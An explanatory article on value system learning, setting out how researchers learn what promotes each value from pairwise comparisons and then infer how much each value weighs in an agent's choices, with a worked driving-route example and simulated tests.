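# Learning what promotes each value and how much each value matters, separately or together

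## The task: what a value means and how much it matters

Value system learning is the problem of inferring, from what agents say and do, what their values mean in practice and how much each value matters in their decisions. In this literature, an agent is a person, or software acting on a person's behalf, that makes choices. The problem arises in research on value alignment, which aims to build AI systems whose behaviour fits human values, because designers easily make mistakes when they write those values as formulas by hand.

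In everyday talk about values, people do not separate what a value means from how much it matters. Someone who says that safety matters to her has not said what makes one option safer than another, or how much convenience she would give up for safety. A mistake about what a value means can lead to a mistake about how much it matters.

Researchers at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid treat learning what promotes each value and learning how much each value matters as separate tasks. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate it with an example small enough to work by hand, in which a driver chooses between two routes.

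### Two routes and two values

A driver can cut through the city centre or take the highway. The city route is quicker but burns a lot of fuel because of congestion. The highway takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. The choice involves two values, efficiency and sustainability. So far these are only value labels, names that don't specify what counts as promoting each value. Efficiency, for example, might mean saving time, money or distance.

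The routes are the entities, the general term for whatever is being judged. In government policy, the entities might be the outcomes of different policies. In a task that unfolds over time, they are trajectories, meaning sequences of states and the actions taken in them.

An alignment function gives each entity a number for how far it promotes one value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score efficiency as the negative of the trip's time cost, and sustainability as the negative of a cost that depends on fuel consumption. Scores closer to zero are therefore better.

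| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with efficiency counting double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The grounding is the set of alignment functions for all the values, and it defines what the value labels mean in this domain. For the city route, the grounding is the pair (−1.8, −2.0). Replacing the fuel score with a score for noise in residential streets would change what the label "sustainability" means.

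A value system is an agent's ranking of the entities, with ties allowed, based on the grounding and the importance the agent gives each value. This driver gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability. The city route totals 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4, so the driver ranks the highway higher.

The highway comes out ahead even though the driver cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient. The city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which doubles to 0.6 when weighted, but the highway leads by 0.8 on sustainability. The driver would have to weight efficiency more than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability (0.8 divided by 0.3) for the city route to come out ahead. Under a model in which the most important value decides and the others only break ties, the driver would take the city route.

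In general, with m values, the total for an entity e is

w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e),

where A₁ to Aₘ are the alignment functions and w₁ to wₘ are the weights: non-negative numbers that sum to one and state how heavily the agent counts each value. Two to one becomes 2/3 and 1/3. The totals shrink to about −1.87 and −1.80, and the ranking stays as it was.

A weight is a rate of exchange between two scales. This driver would accept up to two units of extra fuel cost to save one unit of time cost, and "twice as important" has no meaning apart from those units. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make this point when they warn readers to interpret such sums with care.

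Different weights can also produce the same ranking. Equal weights of one half each give the city route −1.9 and the highway −1.65, so the highway again scores higher. A driver who counts the values equally would therefore choose the same route as one who counts efficiency double. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two such scoring rules equivalent over a set of entities when they rank the set the same way, and they require the learner to find only an equivalent rule. Such a rule is enough to predict choices within the set, but not to infer a person's priorities from its weights.

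### The two tasks

In the route example the scores and the weights were given. In the learning problem both are unknown, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recover them in two consecutive steps:

1. Value grounding learning. The input is the list of value labels and, for each label, a collection of per-value comparisons: judgements of which of two entities better promotes that one value, whatever the judge prefers overall. The output is one alignment function per label, which together make up the grounding.
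2. Value system identification. The input is the grounding and a record of one agent's overall choices, meaning actual choices or stated preferences that reflect all the agent's values at once. The output is a rule that ranks entities as the agent would. With a weighted sum, finding the rule comes down to finding the weights.

"The highway is the more sustainable of the two" is a per-value comparison, while "I took the highway" is an overall choice. Sequential learning starts with the grounding, fixes it, and then learns the weights. Joint learning adjusts both in one procedure, so each can influence the other.

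Getting from comparisons to scores takes a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one entity is preferred:

P(e over e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)).

The highway scores 0.8 higher than the city route on sustainability, which gives it a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.69. The city route scores only 0.3 higher on efficiency and gets 0.57. Equal scores give one half. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both has no effect, but doubling both raises the 0.69 to 0.83. Most researchers use the formula to describe judges who are somewhat unpredictable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use it as a fixed measure of how strongly one trajectory beats another on a value. A learning algorithm then searches for scores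 whose Bradley-Terry probabilities match the comparisons.

The standard model for choices made step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one reward per value and call the result a Markov Value Decision Process. In the road example, the states are one-way stretches of street, and an action is the choice of the next stretch at a junction. A trip's alignment with a value is the sum of that value's rewards along the way. If the city route has two stretches that score (−0.8, −0.9) and (−1.0, −1.1) on efficiency and sustainability, the total is (−1.8, −2.0), as before. Giving efficiency twice the weight of sustainability yields −2.5 and −3.1 for the two stretches, which add up to −5.6,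 again as before. Because the order of weighting and adding makes no difference, an agent's whole value system can be expressed as a single reward for each step, and standard methods for finding the best behaviour under one reward apply without change.

The second task comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes it was the best available by the agent's own standards, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, any efficiency weight below about 0.73 explains the driver who always takes the highway. The two-stage scheme narrows the search because the grounding already supplies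 the reward for each value. The learner only has to find the weights, which with two values means finding a single number.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of success for each task. Coherence is the share of agents' per-value comparisons that a learned grounding reproduces, averaged over agents. Representativeness is the share of agents' overall choices that the learned value systems reproduce, also averaged over agents. A comparison counts as reproduced when the model's probability falls on the same side of one half as the agent's answer, however far it is from that answer. Both measures check only predictions, so a learner that weighted the driver's values equally would score perfectly on his choice between the two routes even though it had his priorities wrong.

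### Where the split came from

An earlier paper, *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), divides value inference differently, into three steps. Identification means finding which values are relevant to a context. Estimation means working out how each person prioritises those values, based on their actions and the reasons they give for them. Aggregation means combining the individual value systems into one for the society. A value system here is typically a ranking of the values themselves, with freedom above safety, for example, or below it during a pandemic.

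None of the three steps learns what freedom or safety amounts to. Liscio and colleagues' example of a public consultation on COVID-19 rules shows this gap. The system's estimate for one participant, Amber, differs noticeably from its estimate for society as a whole, and her software agent considers three possible causes: the list of values may leave out something she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from everybody else at all. The agent does not separately consider that Amber might mean something different by "safety" than the other participants do, though the first cause could perhaps be stretched to cover this. Liscio and colleagues do recognise that people interpret values differently in different contexts, and they favour lists of values defined for the context at hand, but a definition in words is not enough to score one proposed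 rule against another.

Research on value awareness, which was developing at the same time, supplied the missing account of what a value means. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier systems for using values as labels that programmers attached to particular options or plans. They called an agent "value-aware" only if it explicitly represents what its values mean in operation. They proposed expressing each value as a goal that depends on context. Gender equality at work becomes equal pay and career advancement for equal work, while at home it becomes an even division of domestic tasks. Equality of wealth becomes a goal that the agent checks against the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. A separate threshold represents the value's importance by setting how far the agent insists on the goal.

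Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, also separate what a value means from how much it matters, and they show why with a real case from their work on uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. In a second community, volunteers supported older people, who mostly asked for help and seldom volunteered. The first definition made the older people unfair, so fairness there came to mean an even workload among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno arrange such meanings in a taxonomy that runs from the abstract value down to properties a computer can check, and they separately assign each node a number for its importance.

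In both proposals, the meanings come mainly from people. Montes and colleagues have a human designer supply the goals, and the uHelp taxonomy grew out of conversations with users. *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop chapter by Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues (2025), moved from specifying meanings to learning them. Its framework first learns the groundings, then identifies the value systems. The 2026 article revises and extends that framework. It treats Liscio and colleagues' identification step as already done, places grounding learning before estimation, and leaves aggregation for later.

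### Why learn them apart

The most basic reason is that meanings and priorities show up in different data. Suppose we see only that a driver takes the highway. He may count time double and fuel single, as in the example. Or he may care only about efficiency, and by "efficiency" mean spending less on petrol. Either would explain his choice. Asking him which route is more efficient would distinguish the two explanations, but watching him choose between these routes would not, however often we did it. The two kinds of data also differ in how easy they are to collect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from their own work that per-value comparisons are scarce because they take human experts' time. They conjecture that choices are fairly easy to collect by observing people's everyday behaviour.

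A common grounding also makes agents comparable. If two drivers both have an efficiency weight of 2/3, we can conclude that they have the same priorities only if efficiency means the same thing in both models, which may not be true if we fit a separate grounding to each driver. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a consensual grounding necessary for interpreting and comparing agents' value systems. It describes a society by one grounding, a few value systems built on it, and an assignment of each agent to one of those systems.

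The grounding can also be reused. In a problem with two values, a new driver adds only one unknown number, and the per-value comparisons don't have to be repeated. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the second task would work just as well with a grounding taken from questionnaires instead of learned.

The last reason is that separate parts make decisions easier to explain. Systems that imitate people, or that learn a single reward from human feedback, can behave acceptably without anyone being able to say which values the behaviour serves. With separate parts, a route planner can explain that the highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, enough to justify choosing it even though the user counts efficiency double. The user can then dispute the scores or the weights. But this advantage depends entirely on the quality of the grounding. If the sustainability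 score partly measured travel time, the planner's explanation would be equally clear but wrong.

These are mostly reasons of convenience for modellers. They don't show that human minds keep a value's meaning separate from its importance, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't claim that they do. The researchers cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuition drives most moral judgement, and hypothesise only that their model can represent the results of human deliberation precisely enough.

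### What the model takes for granted

The two-stage scheme assumes that someone has already identified and labelled all the values relevant to the domain. If the model included only efficiency and sustainability, a driver who avoids the highway because it frightens her would appear to have an unusually strong preference for short trips.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also require that some consensus grounding represent all the agents' own understandings "to an acceptable degree". They consider this realistic for some values in medicine, such as autonomy and beneficence, but concede that it can fail in multicultural societies. The two uHelp communities show how easily people can disagree about what a value means.

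Next, values must drive the choices. The agents are rational, meaning they pick whatever their value system ranks highest, and anything else, such as a personal need or an errand on the way, may only break ties. This is a strong condition for real behaviour. For example, the scheme would treat a driver who goes through the city to collect a child from school as someone who cares about efficiency. Liscio and colleagues had already reported a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, that it isn't feasible to estimate how rational a person is and what that person values at the same time. The scheme avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agents are rational.

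When choices unfold over time, the alignment of a trajectory must equal the sum of the scores of its steps. This holds exactly for fuel consumption, but it might not hold for comfort if one very bad stretch of road can ruin an otherwise pleasant drive.

The agent combines its values in a linear sum with no negative weights. Any loss on one value can therefore be offset by a large enough gain on another, which is how the highway made up for its longer travel time. An agent can be indifferent to a value but cannot want less of it. It also cannot have an absolute limit, such as refusing any route above a certain fuel consumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept these restrictions because the weights stay readable. A neural network could capture more complicated preferences, but they expect that it would seriously harm interpretability. For future work, they suggest keeping the sum but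 letting the weights depend on context, so that a driver could favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas.

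## Stage one: learning what promotes each value

Grounding learning turns judgements such as "the highway is the more sustainable of the two" into functions that can score any trajectory. The modeller chooses which features the scores can depend on, collects comparisons of trajectories for each value, and fits a separate reward function for each value.

A feature is an observable property of a state and an action. In the road example, each stretch of street might have two features, travel time and fuel consumption. The reward function for a value takes the features of one step and returns a number, and the sum of these numbers over a trip is the trip's alignment with the value. Judges compare whole trips, but the function scores single steps, so it can also score trips that nobody has judged.

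The choice of features limits what the learner can find, because two stretches with identical features get identical scores on every value. If the modeller records time and fuel but not noise, the sustainability score cannot respond to noise, however many comparisons are used for training.

### Why comparisons rather than demonstrations

An expert could instead demonstrate ideal behaviour for each value, for example by driving as sustainably as possible, and the modeller could apply inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a state in which an agent can take action a, b or c, and an expert demonstrating one value always takes a. Any reward function that scores a highest fits this behaviour. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 for a, b and c fit it, and so do scores of 10, 0 and 9, so the demonstrations don't show whether b is better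 than c.

This matters because people trade values off. Suppose a is a very slow back road that uses hardly any fuel, while b and c are faster. A driver who also cares about efficiency will probably reject a. The choice between b and c may then depend on how much they differ in sustainability, which the demonstrations did not show. Comparisons let the modeller ask about b and c directly.

### Fitting the scores

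Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which learns a reward function from people's comparisons and then trains an agent on it. Christiano and colleagues used the reward function to produce good behaviour, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want the function itself because it defines the value.

The data for one value form a set D of comparisons. Each entry (τ, τ′, y) contains two trajectories and a label y between 0 and 1. A label near 1 means τ promotes the value much more than τ′, a label near 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means they promote it equally. The learner adjusts the parameters θ of a candidate reward function R, usually those of a neural network. R(τ) is the total reward over the steps of τ. The Bradley-Terry model turns R(τ) and R(τ′) into p, the predicted probability that τ promotes the value more than τ′.

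The learner then looks for the parameters that minimise the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from labels:

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and dividing by their number, |D|, gives an average. The term y log p makes the loss large when the label favours τ but the predicted probability for τ is low. The term (1 − y) log(1 − p) does the same for τ′. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign at the front means the loss is never negative, and lower values are better.

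The label for the highway against the city route on sustainability is 0.69. If both routes start with equal scores, the prediction p is 0.5 and the loss on this pair is 0.693. When the highway's lead reaches 0.8, p is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.619. If the lead grows until p is 0.9, the loss rises to 0.787. The loss is lowest, though still above zero, when the prediction equals the label, and at that point the learned lead equals the true lead.

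The algorithm that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call Value Grounding Learning searches for this point by gradient descent, which means making many small adjustments that each reduce the loss:

1. Set the parameters of the network to starting values.
2. Draw a batch of comparisons from D.
3. Compute p for each pair in the batch with the current reward function.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the batch.
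5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again with the next value.

For each pair, the adjustment pushes the lead of τ over τ′ in proportion to y − p. In the example, the push starts at 0.19 and shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the label. The algorithm's update line in the accepted manuscript omits the minus sign of the loss, so implementing it as written would move the predictions away from the labels.

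### What to ask the judges

The easiest label for a judge to give is a win, a loss or a tie, which sets y to 1, 0 or one half. These labels fix the order of the trajectories but not how far apart their scores should be. With y = 1, the loss on a pair is −log p, which keeps falling as the winner's lead in score grows, from 0.69 at equal scores to 0.37 when p is 0.69 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. If the judgements are all consistent with one ranking and contain no ties, the learner can always reduce the loss by spreading the scores further apart. How far it spreads them then depends on when training stops or on limits built into the network.

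Disagreement among judges can supply some of the missing information. If 69 out of 100 judges consider the highway more sustainable, the average label is 0.69 and the learner finds a lead of 0.8. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest combining different agents' binary judgements or ratings in this general way to approximate a society's consensus. But the share of judges who agree measures unanimity, which can differ a lot from the size of the difference. If all 100 agreed that one route burns a teaspoon less fuel than another, the label would be 1.

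The algorithm is designed for labels that quantify the degree of preference, where y is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the true scores. Such a label fixes both the order and the distance, because the lead equals log(y/(1 − y)). A label of 0.69 means a lead of 0.8, and 0.75 means a lead of 1.1. Human judges would find it hard to be this precise, and small errors matter most near the ends of the range. Moving a label from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the lead by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the lead by 0.7.

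When judges cannot give exact degrees, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose calculating them from ratings. Judges rate how well each trajectory promotes the value on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and the modeller puts the ratings into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the true scores. If the highway gets 4 for sustainability and the city route gets 3, the label is 0.73. Ratings can save a lot of work, because a judge who rates 100 trips once each provides labels for 4,950 pairs, as long as the judge uses the scale consistently.

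By convention, the conversion counts one point on the rating scale as one unit of score. On a ten-point scale, the same judge might give the two routes 8 and 6, which yields a label of 0.88 and a lead twice as large. If judges rated sustainability out of ten and efficiency out of five, the learned sustainability function could be right except for being stretched relative to the efficiency function. This scale error matters once an agent's weights combine the two.

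Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have also tested a similar framework that needs only win, loss or tie judgements. They used a real dataset, but its decisions were single choices, not sequences of steps.

### How much exact labels can recover

The case for quantified labels rests on two mathematical results. Proposition 1 in the article assumes that the labels come from a true reward function that the network can represent, that training finds the minimum of the loss, and that a chain of comparisons links any two trajectories in the data. Under these conditions, the learned score of every trajectory in the data equals its true score plus the same constant.

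In the proof, the loss is at its minimum only when the prediction equals the label for every pair. A Bradley-Terry probability corresponds to exactly one difference in scores, so the learned difference equals the true difference. The learned scores of both trajectories in a pair therefore differ from their true scores by the same amount. The next comparison in the chain shares a trajectory with this one, so its scores are off by that amount too, and so on through the data.

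Suppose that judges compare the highway with the city route, and the city route with a ring road whose true sustainability score is −1.6. The labels imply that the highway is 0.8 better than the city route and the ring road 0.4 better. The learner can infer that the highway is 0.4 better than the ring road, although nobody has compared them. It might give the highway, ring road and city route scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 instead of the true −1.2, −1.6 and −2.0. The extra 2.0 doesn't change the ranking, because it raises every route's weighted total equally.

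Proposition 1 covers only trajectories that appear in the data. Proposition 3 extends the result to all trajectories under the stronger assumption that the reward is linear in the features. If the features are time and fuel, for example, a linear reward is one coefficient times the time plus another times the fuel. For p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are then enough to recover the reward function exactly, with no unknown constant.

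There are p + 1 unknowns: the learner's possible error in each of the p coefficients, and the one constant that Proposition 1 leaves undetermined. Each trajectory gives one equation in these unknowns. To check whether the trajectories are well chosen, the modeller makes a table with one row per trajectory, containing its total for each feature and a final 1. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the only solution is that all the errors are zero.

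A bad choice of trips shows what the condition rules out. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the highway takes 2.1 and 1.2. A third trip, halfway between them, takes 1.95 and 1.6. For all three trips, eight times the time plus three times the fuel equals 20.4. The learner could add any multiple of that sum to the sustainability function without changing any comparison between the trips, and the function would then partly measure travel time. This is a mixing error, which occurs when the alignment function learned for one value partly measures another. Replacing the third trip with one that takes 2.5 units of time and 2.2 of fuel would reveal the error, because the sum for that trip would be 26.6.

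In practice, learners need far more than p + 1 trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that modellers generally don't know whether the reward is linear in their features, or which comparisons would satisfy the condition. The result also depends on exact labels. The minimum number of trajectories leaves no spare comparisons to average out mistakes, so if a judge answers 0.75 when the true degree is 0.69, the coefficients will be wrong.

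### Two simulated tests

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated environments. They knew the true reward functions in both, so they could compute exact labels and compare what the algorithm learned with those functions.

The first environment, Roadworld, is an extract of the Shanghai road network with 714 road segments as its states. The three values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and their rewards are the negatives of a segment's fuel consumption, discomfort and travel time. Each of these quantities equals the segment's length times a fixed number for its type of road, and is then scaled so that all three have similar ranges.

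| Road type | Fuel | Comfort cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

In the second environment, Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. It can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, suppress it aggressively, prepare equipment or update its knowledge of the building. The values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The published article by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues lists these five actions and 400 states, one for each combination of five fire intensities, five occupancy levels, two states of equipment, two levels of knowledge and four conditions of the firefighter. The accepted manuscript lists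 seven actions and 1,200 states but reports identical accuracies.

The trajectories came from a simulated agent that took a random action 80% of the time and otherwise took the best action for the value in question. The data therefore included plenty of poor behaviour, unlike demonstrations of ideal behaviour. For each value, Firefighters had 10,000 compared pairs drawn from 9,000 trajectories, and Roadworld had 7,000 pairs drawn from 2,500. Linking 9,000 trajectories in one chain takes at least 8,999 comparisons, so the Firefighters data had only about 1,000 more than that minimum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

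To test the learned groundings, they drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and computed each trajectory's weighted total with the true grounding and again with the learned one. They used the same weights both times, so any difference in which trajectory ranked higher had to come from the grounding. They treated totals within 0.04 of each other as ties, which affected fewer than 7% of the pairs.

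In Roadworld, the learned grounding reproduced 100% of the preferences under all ten sets of weights tested. In Firefighters, it reproduced 99.5% when only professionalism counted, 98.7% when only proximity counted, and at least 98.7% but less than 99.5% under each of the four mixtures of the two.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the rewards. In Roadworld every reward is a linear function of the features, whereas in Firefighters the rewards follow rules that depend on context. Preparing equipment scores 0.5 for professionalism if the equipment is not ready and −1 if it already is. Aggressive suppression of a fire scores 0.3 without ready equipment and 0.6 with it. A linear function that adds separate contributions from the action and the equipment cannot represent both rules, because ready equipment would have to add the same amount whichever action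 the agent took. The Firefighters learner therefore used a neural network with three hidden layers, which had to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories which combinations of action and situation mattered.

The perfect result in Roadworld is less impressive than it looks because the task was easy. The learner received three inputs, the negatives of fuel, comfort cost and time, and the true reward for each value was one of these inputs. For each value, the learner only had to find three coefficients, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had constrained to be non-negative and to sum to one. To learn sustainability, for example, it only had to give the fuel input all the weight.

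Firefighters is a better test of whether the method can learn a complicated meaning, and an error rate of around 1% is a good result. But the test may make the learner look somewhat better than it is. A trajectory's score is the sum of up to 50 step rewards, so errors in individual steps can partly cancel out. Random pairs are also likely to include many easy cases, whereas a person deciding what to do usually compares a few good options.

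More importantly, no human judged anything in either simulation. The labels were exact, and there were more of them than most projects could collect. The Firefighters simulation used 20,000 comparisons for two values. One person spending half a minute on each would need about 167 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that experiments with real data on sequential decisions have yet to be done.

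High accuracy also shows only that the learner reproduced the labels, which may not capture the value. The Firefighters rules may contain an error of this kind. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe evacuation as less professional when the fire is intense and the agent knows little about the building. The formula in their appendix lowers the professionalism of evacuation as the fire intensifies, but it deducts a further 0.1 when the agent's knowledge is good. A learner that matched the true rewards perfectly would learn this deduction as part of professionalism.

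### How the grounding goes wrong

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a learner may connect a value to the wrong attribute because of a spurious correlation in the data. This could easily happen in Roadworld. Suppose judges only compare primary roads with residential streets of the same length. The primary road uses less fuel, 12 against 20, and takes less time, 14.29 against 66.67. A function that measured time would therefore rank every pair on sustainability just as the judges did. Including a tertiary road, for example, would reveal the mistake. It uses less fuel than a primary road but takes 3.5 times as long, so a score based on time would wrongly rank the primary road as more sustainable.

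More judgements of the same kind would not help, since both explanations fit all of them. The modeller would need comparisons in which fuel favours one option and time favours the other. If fuel were not a recorded feature, even those comparisons would show only that something was missing.

The selection of judges is another source of error. In Roadworld, comfort cost rises with speed, so a primary road has a comfort cost of 30 and a residential street has a comfort cost of 1. Nervous drivers might agree with that, while people who get carsick from stopping and turning might prefer the primary road. If a modeller consulted only nervous drivers, the learned function would apply their idea of comfort to everyone. If the modeller consulted both groups equally and averaged their answers, the label could be 0.5, the same as for two roads that everybody finds equally comfortable, and the learned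 function would assign the two types of road nearly the same comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for data that represent the whole group fairly, but a representative panel can still disagree about what a value means.

Errors can also go unnoticed when judges never compare certain trajectories with each other. Suppose they compare city trips only with city trips and rural trips only with rural trips. This breaks the chain required by Proposition 1, so the scores in each group can be off by a different constant. The scores would still agree with all the judges' comparisons, but they could rank a city trip wrongly against a rural trip. Using one reward function for both groups can fix this, but only if the same features determine the value in the same way in both groups.

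Comparing only trajectories of equal length leaves a similar gap. If the learned reward were 0.1 too high at every step, every 50-step trajectory would score 5 too high, and comparing these trajectories with each other would not reveal the error. A 10-step trajectory would score only 1 too high, so a 50-step trajectory would have an undeserved advantage of 4 over it. In Firefighters, the network design prevented this by restricting outputs to between −1 and 1. The true rewards covered that whole range, so the learned rewards could not all be too high by the same amount. A modeller learning what people mean by comfort has no such known range to build in.

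For future work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest active learning, in which the learner chooses which comparisons to request next. It could request a comparison between a city trip and a rural one, or between a fast road that burns a lot of fuel and a slow one that burns little. New comparisons would also help when a value's meaning changes over time, because a fixed set cannot show that change.

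## Putting the values on a common scale

A learned grounding can rank every route correctly on efficiency and on sustainability and still lead to the wrong weights. The weights multiply the scores, so they depend on how far apart the scores are, which a correct ranking doesn't determine.

Suppose a learner gets the efficiency scores of the two routes right but makes the sustainability scores half as large as they should be.

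| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability, halved | Total at 2 to 1 | Total at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −1.0 | −4.6 | −2.8 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −0.6 | −4.8 | −2.7 |

The highway still scores higher on sustainability, so the grounding matches every per-value comparison and has perfect coherence. But when efficiency counts double, the city route now scores higher overall, although the driver prefers the highway. Equal weights put the highway ahead again. They give totals of −2.8 and −2.7, exactly half the original −5.6 and −5.4, and would halve the total of any other route too. A modeller who uses this grounding will therefore report that the driver cares equally about the two values.

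### When one grounding can replace another

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define what a learned grounding has to get right (2026, Definition 7). Two groundings are equivalent over a set of trajectories if they put every pair of trajectories in the same order under every linear weighting. The same weights apply to both groundings, so the definition doesn't allow a repair like the one above. The halved grounding fails because it reverses the order of the routes under weights of two to one.

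Proposition 2 gives a condition that guarantees equivalence. Let A(τ) be the list of a trajectory's true scores, one per value, and Â(τ) the list of its learned scores. The two groundings are equivalent if, for every trajectory,

Â(τ) = b·A(τ) + K,

where b is a single positive number and K is a list of constants, one per value. To see why, take two trajectories and compute their weighted totals. Multiplying both totals by b keeps their order, and the constants then change both by the same amount. The sustainability scores can all be 2.0 too high and the efficiency scores all 0.5 too low, and the ranking survives. But b has to be the same for both values.

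Exact labels meet this condition. By Proposition 1, each learned score then equals the true score plus a constant, so b is 1 for every value, at least on the trajectories in the data.

Win-or-lose labels guarantee much less. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* defines a grounding as a set of rankings, one per value. Under that definition, the true scores and the halved scores represent the same grounding, so a weight has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the alignment functions.

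A learner can also rank options correctly on each value but score them in a way that no weights can correct. In the supplement to their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with three options. The first scores (1, 0) on two values, the second scores (0, 1), and the third falls between them on both. The agent likes the first option best and the third least. If the third option scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this order, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the learner gives it (0.3, 0.7) instead, every per-value ranking is still correct, but the third option's total always lies between the other two, so it can never come last. Simply stretching a value's scale is a milder error because different weights can compensate for it, but this also makes it easier to miss.

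### The weight that makes up for a stretch

Suppose the learned function for value i is bᵢAᵢ + Kᵢ, where the stretch bᵢ can differ from value to value. With weights v₁ to vₘ, the learned total for an entity e is

v₁b₁A₁(e) + … + vₘbₘAₘ(e) + a constant.

This total ranks entities as the agent does if each product vᵢbᵢ is proportional to the agent's true weight wᵢ. The weights that achieve this and sum to one are

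vᵢ = (wᵢ/bᵢ) / (w₁/b₁ + … + wₘ/bₘ).

Stretching a value's function therefore lowers its weight. For the driver, efficiency gives 2/1 and sustainability gives 1/0.5. Both equal 2, so the two values get equal weights. If the learner had doubled the sustainability scores instead of halving them, the ratio of efficiency to sustainability would have been four to one, and the efficiency weight would have been 0.8.

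The same thing happens when an economist converts prices from euros to cents. The coefficient on price becomes a hundred times smaller, though buyers care about money as much as before. The weights on learned alignment functions are easier to misread because those functions have no unit.

A modeller who fits the weights to the stretched grounding can still predict choices well but will misread what the weights mean. Predictions can fail when the weights come from somewhere else, such as a questionnaire or another grounding. With the true scores, a driver chooses the highway if they weight efficiency less than about 2.67 times as heavily as sustainability. With the halved scores, that limit drops to 1.33 (0.4 divided by 0.3), so the model would get this choice wrong for every driver whose ratio lies between the two limits.

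Comparisons between agents are more reliable. Suppose a second driver really weights the two values equally. Under the halved grounding, the first driver's ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight is 1 instead of 2, and the second driver's is 1/2 instead of 1. The first driver's ratio is still twice the second's, because the shared grounding rescales both ratios by the same factor. So the modeller can tell which driver leans more towards efficiency, but not whether either cares more about efficiency than about sustainability.

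### Where the scale comes from

Win-or-lose labels can carry some information about how far apart two rewards are if the judges sometimes make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that this holds when the errors are random and follow the Bradley-Terry model, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

But judges may disagree about a pair because the difference is hard to see, even if it is large. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for how hard a difference is to see. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from a more general one by assuming, among other things, that the scale of the noise equals one. If judges are more consistent on one value than on another, the model can only account for this by putting the fitted scores for the first value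 further apart.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds an attention factor β, which multiplies the true difference between two options before the judge chooses. If β is the same for all pairs, the Bradley-Terry model still fits perfectly, but it recovers β times the true scores. When a modeller learns each value separately, each value's β becomes its stretch bᵢ.

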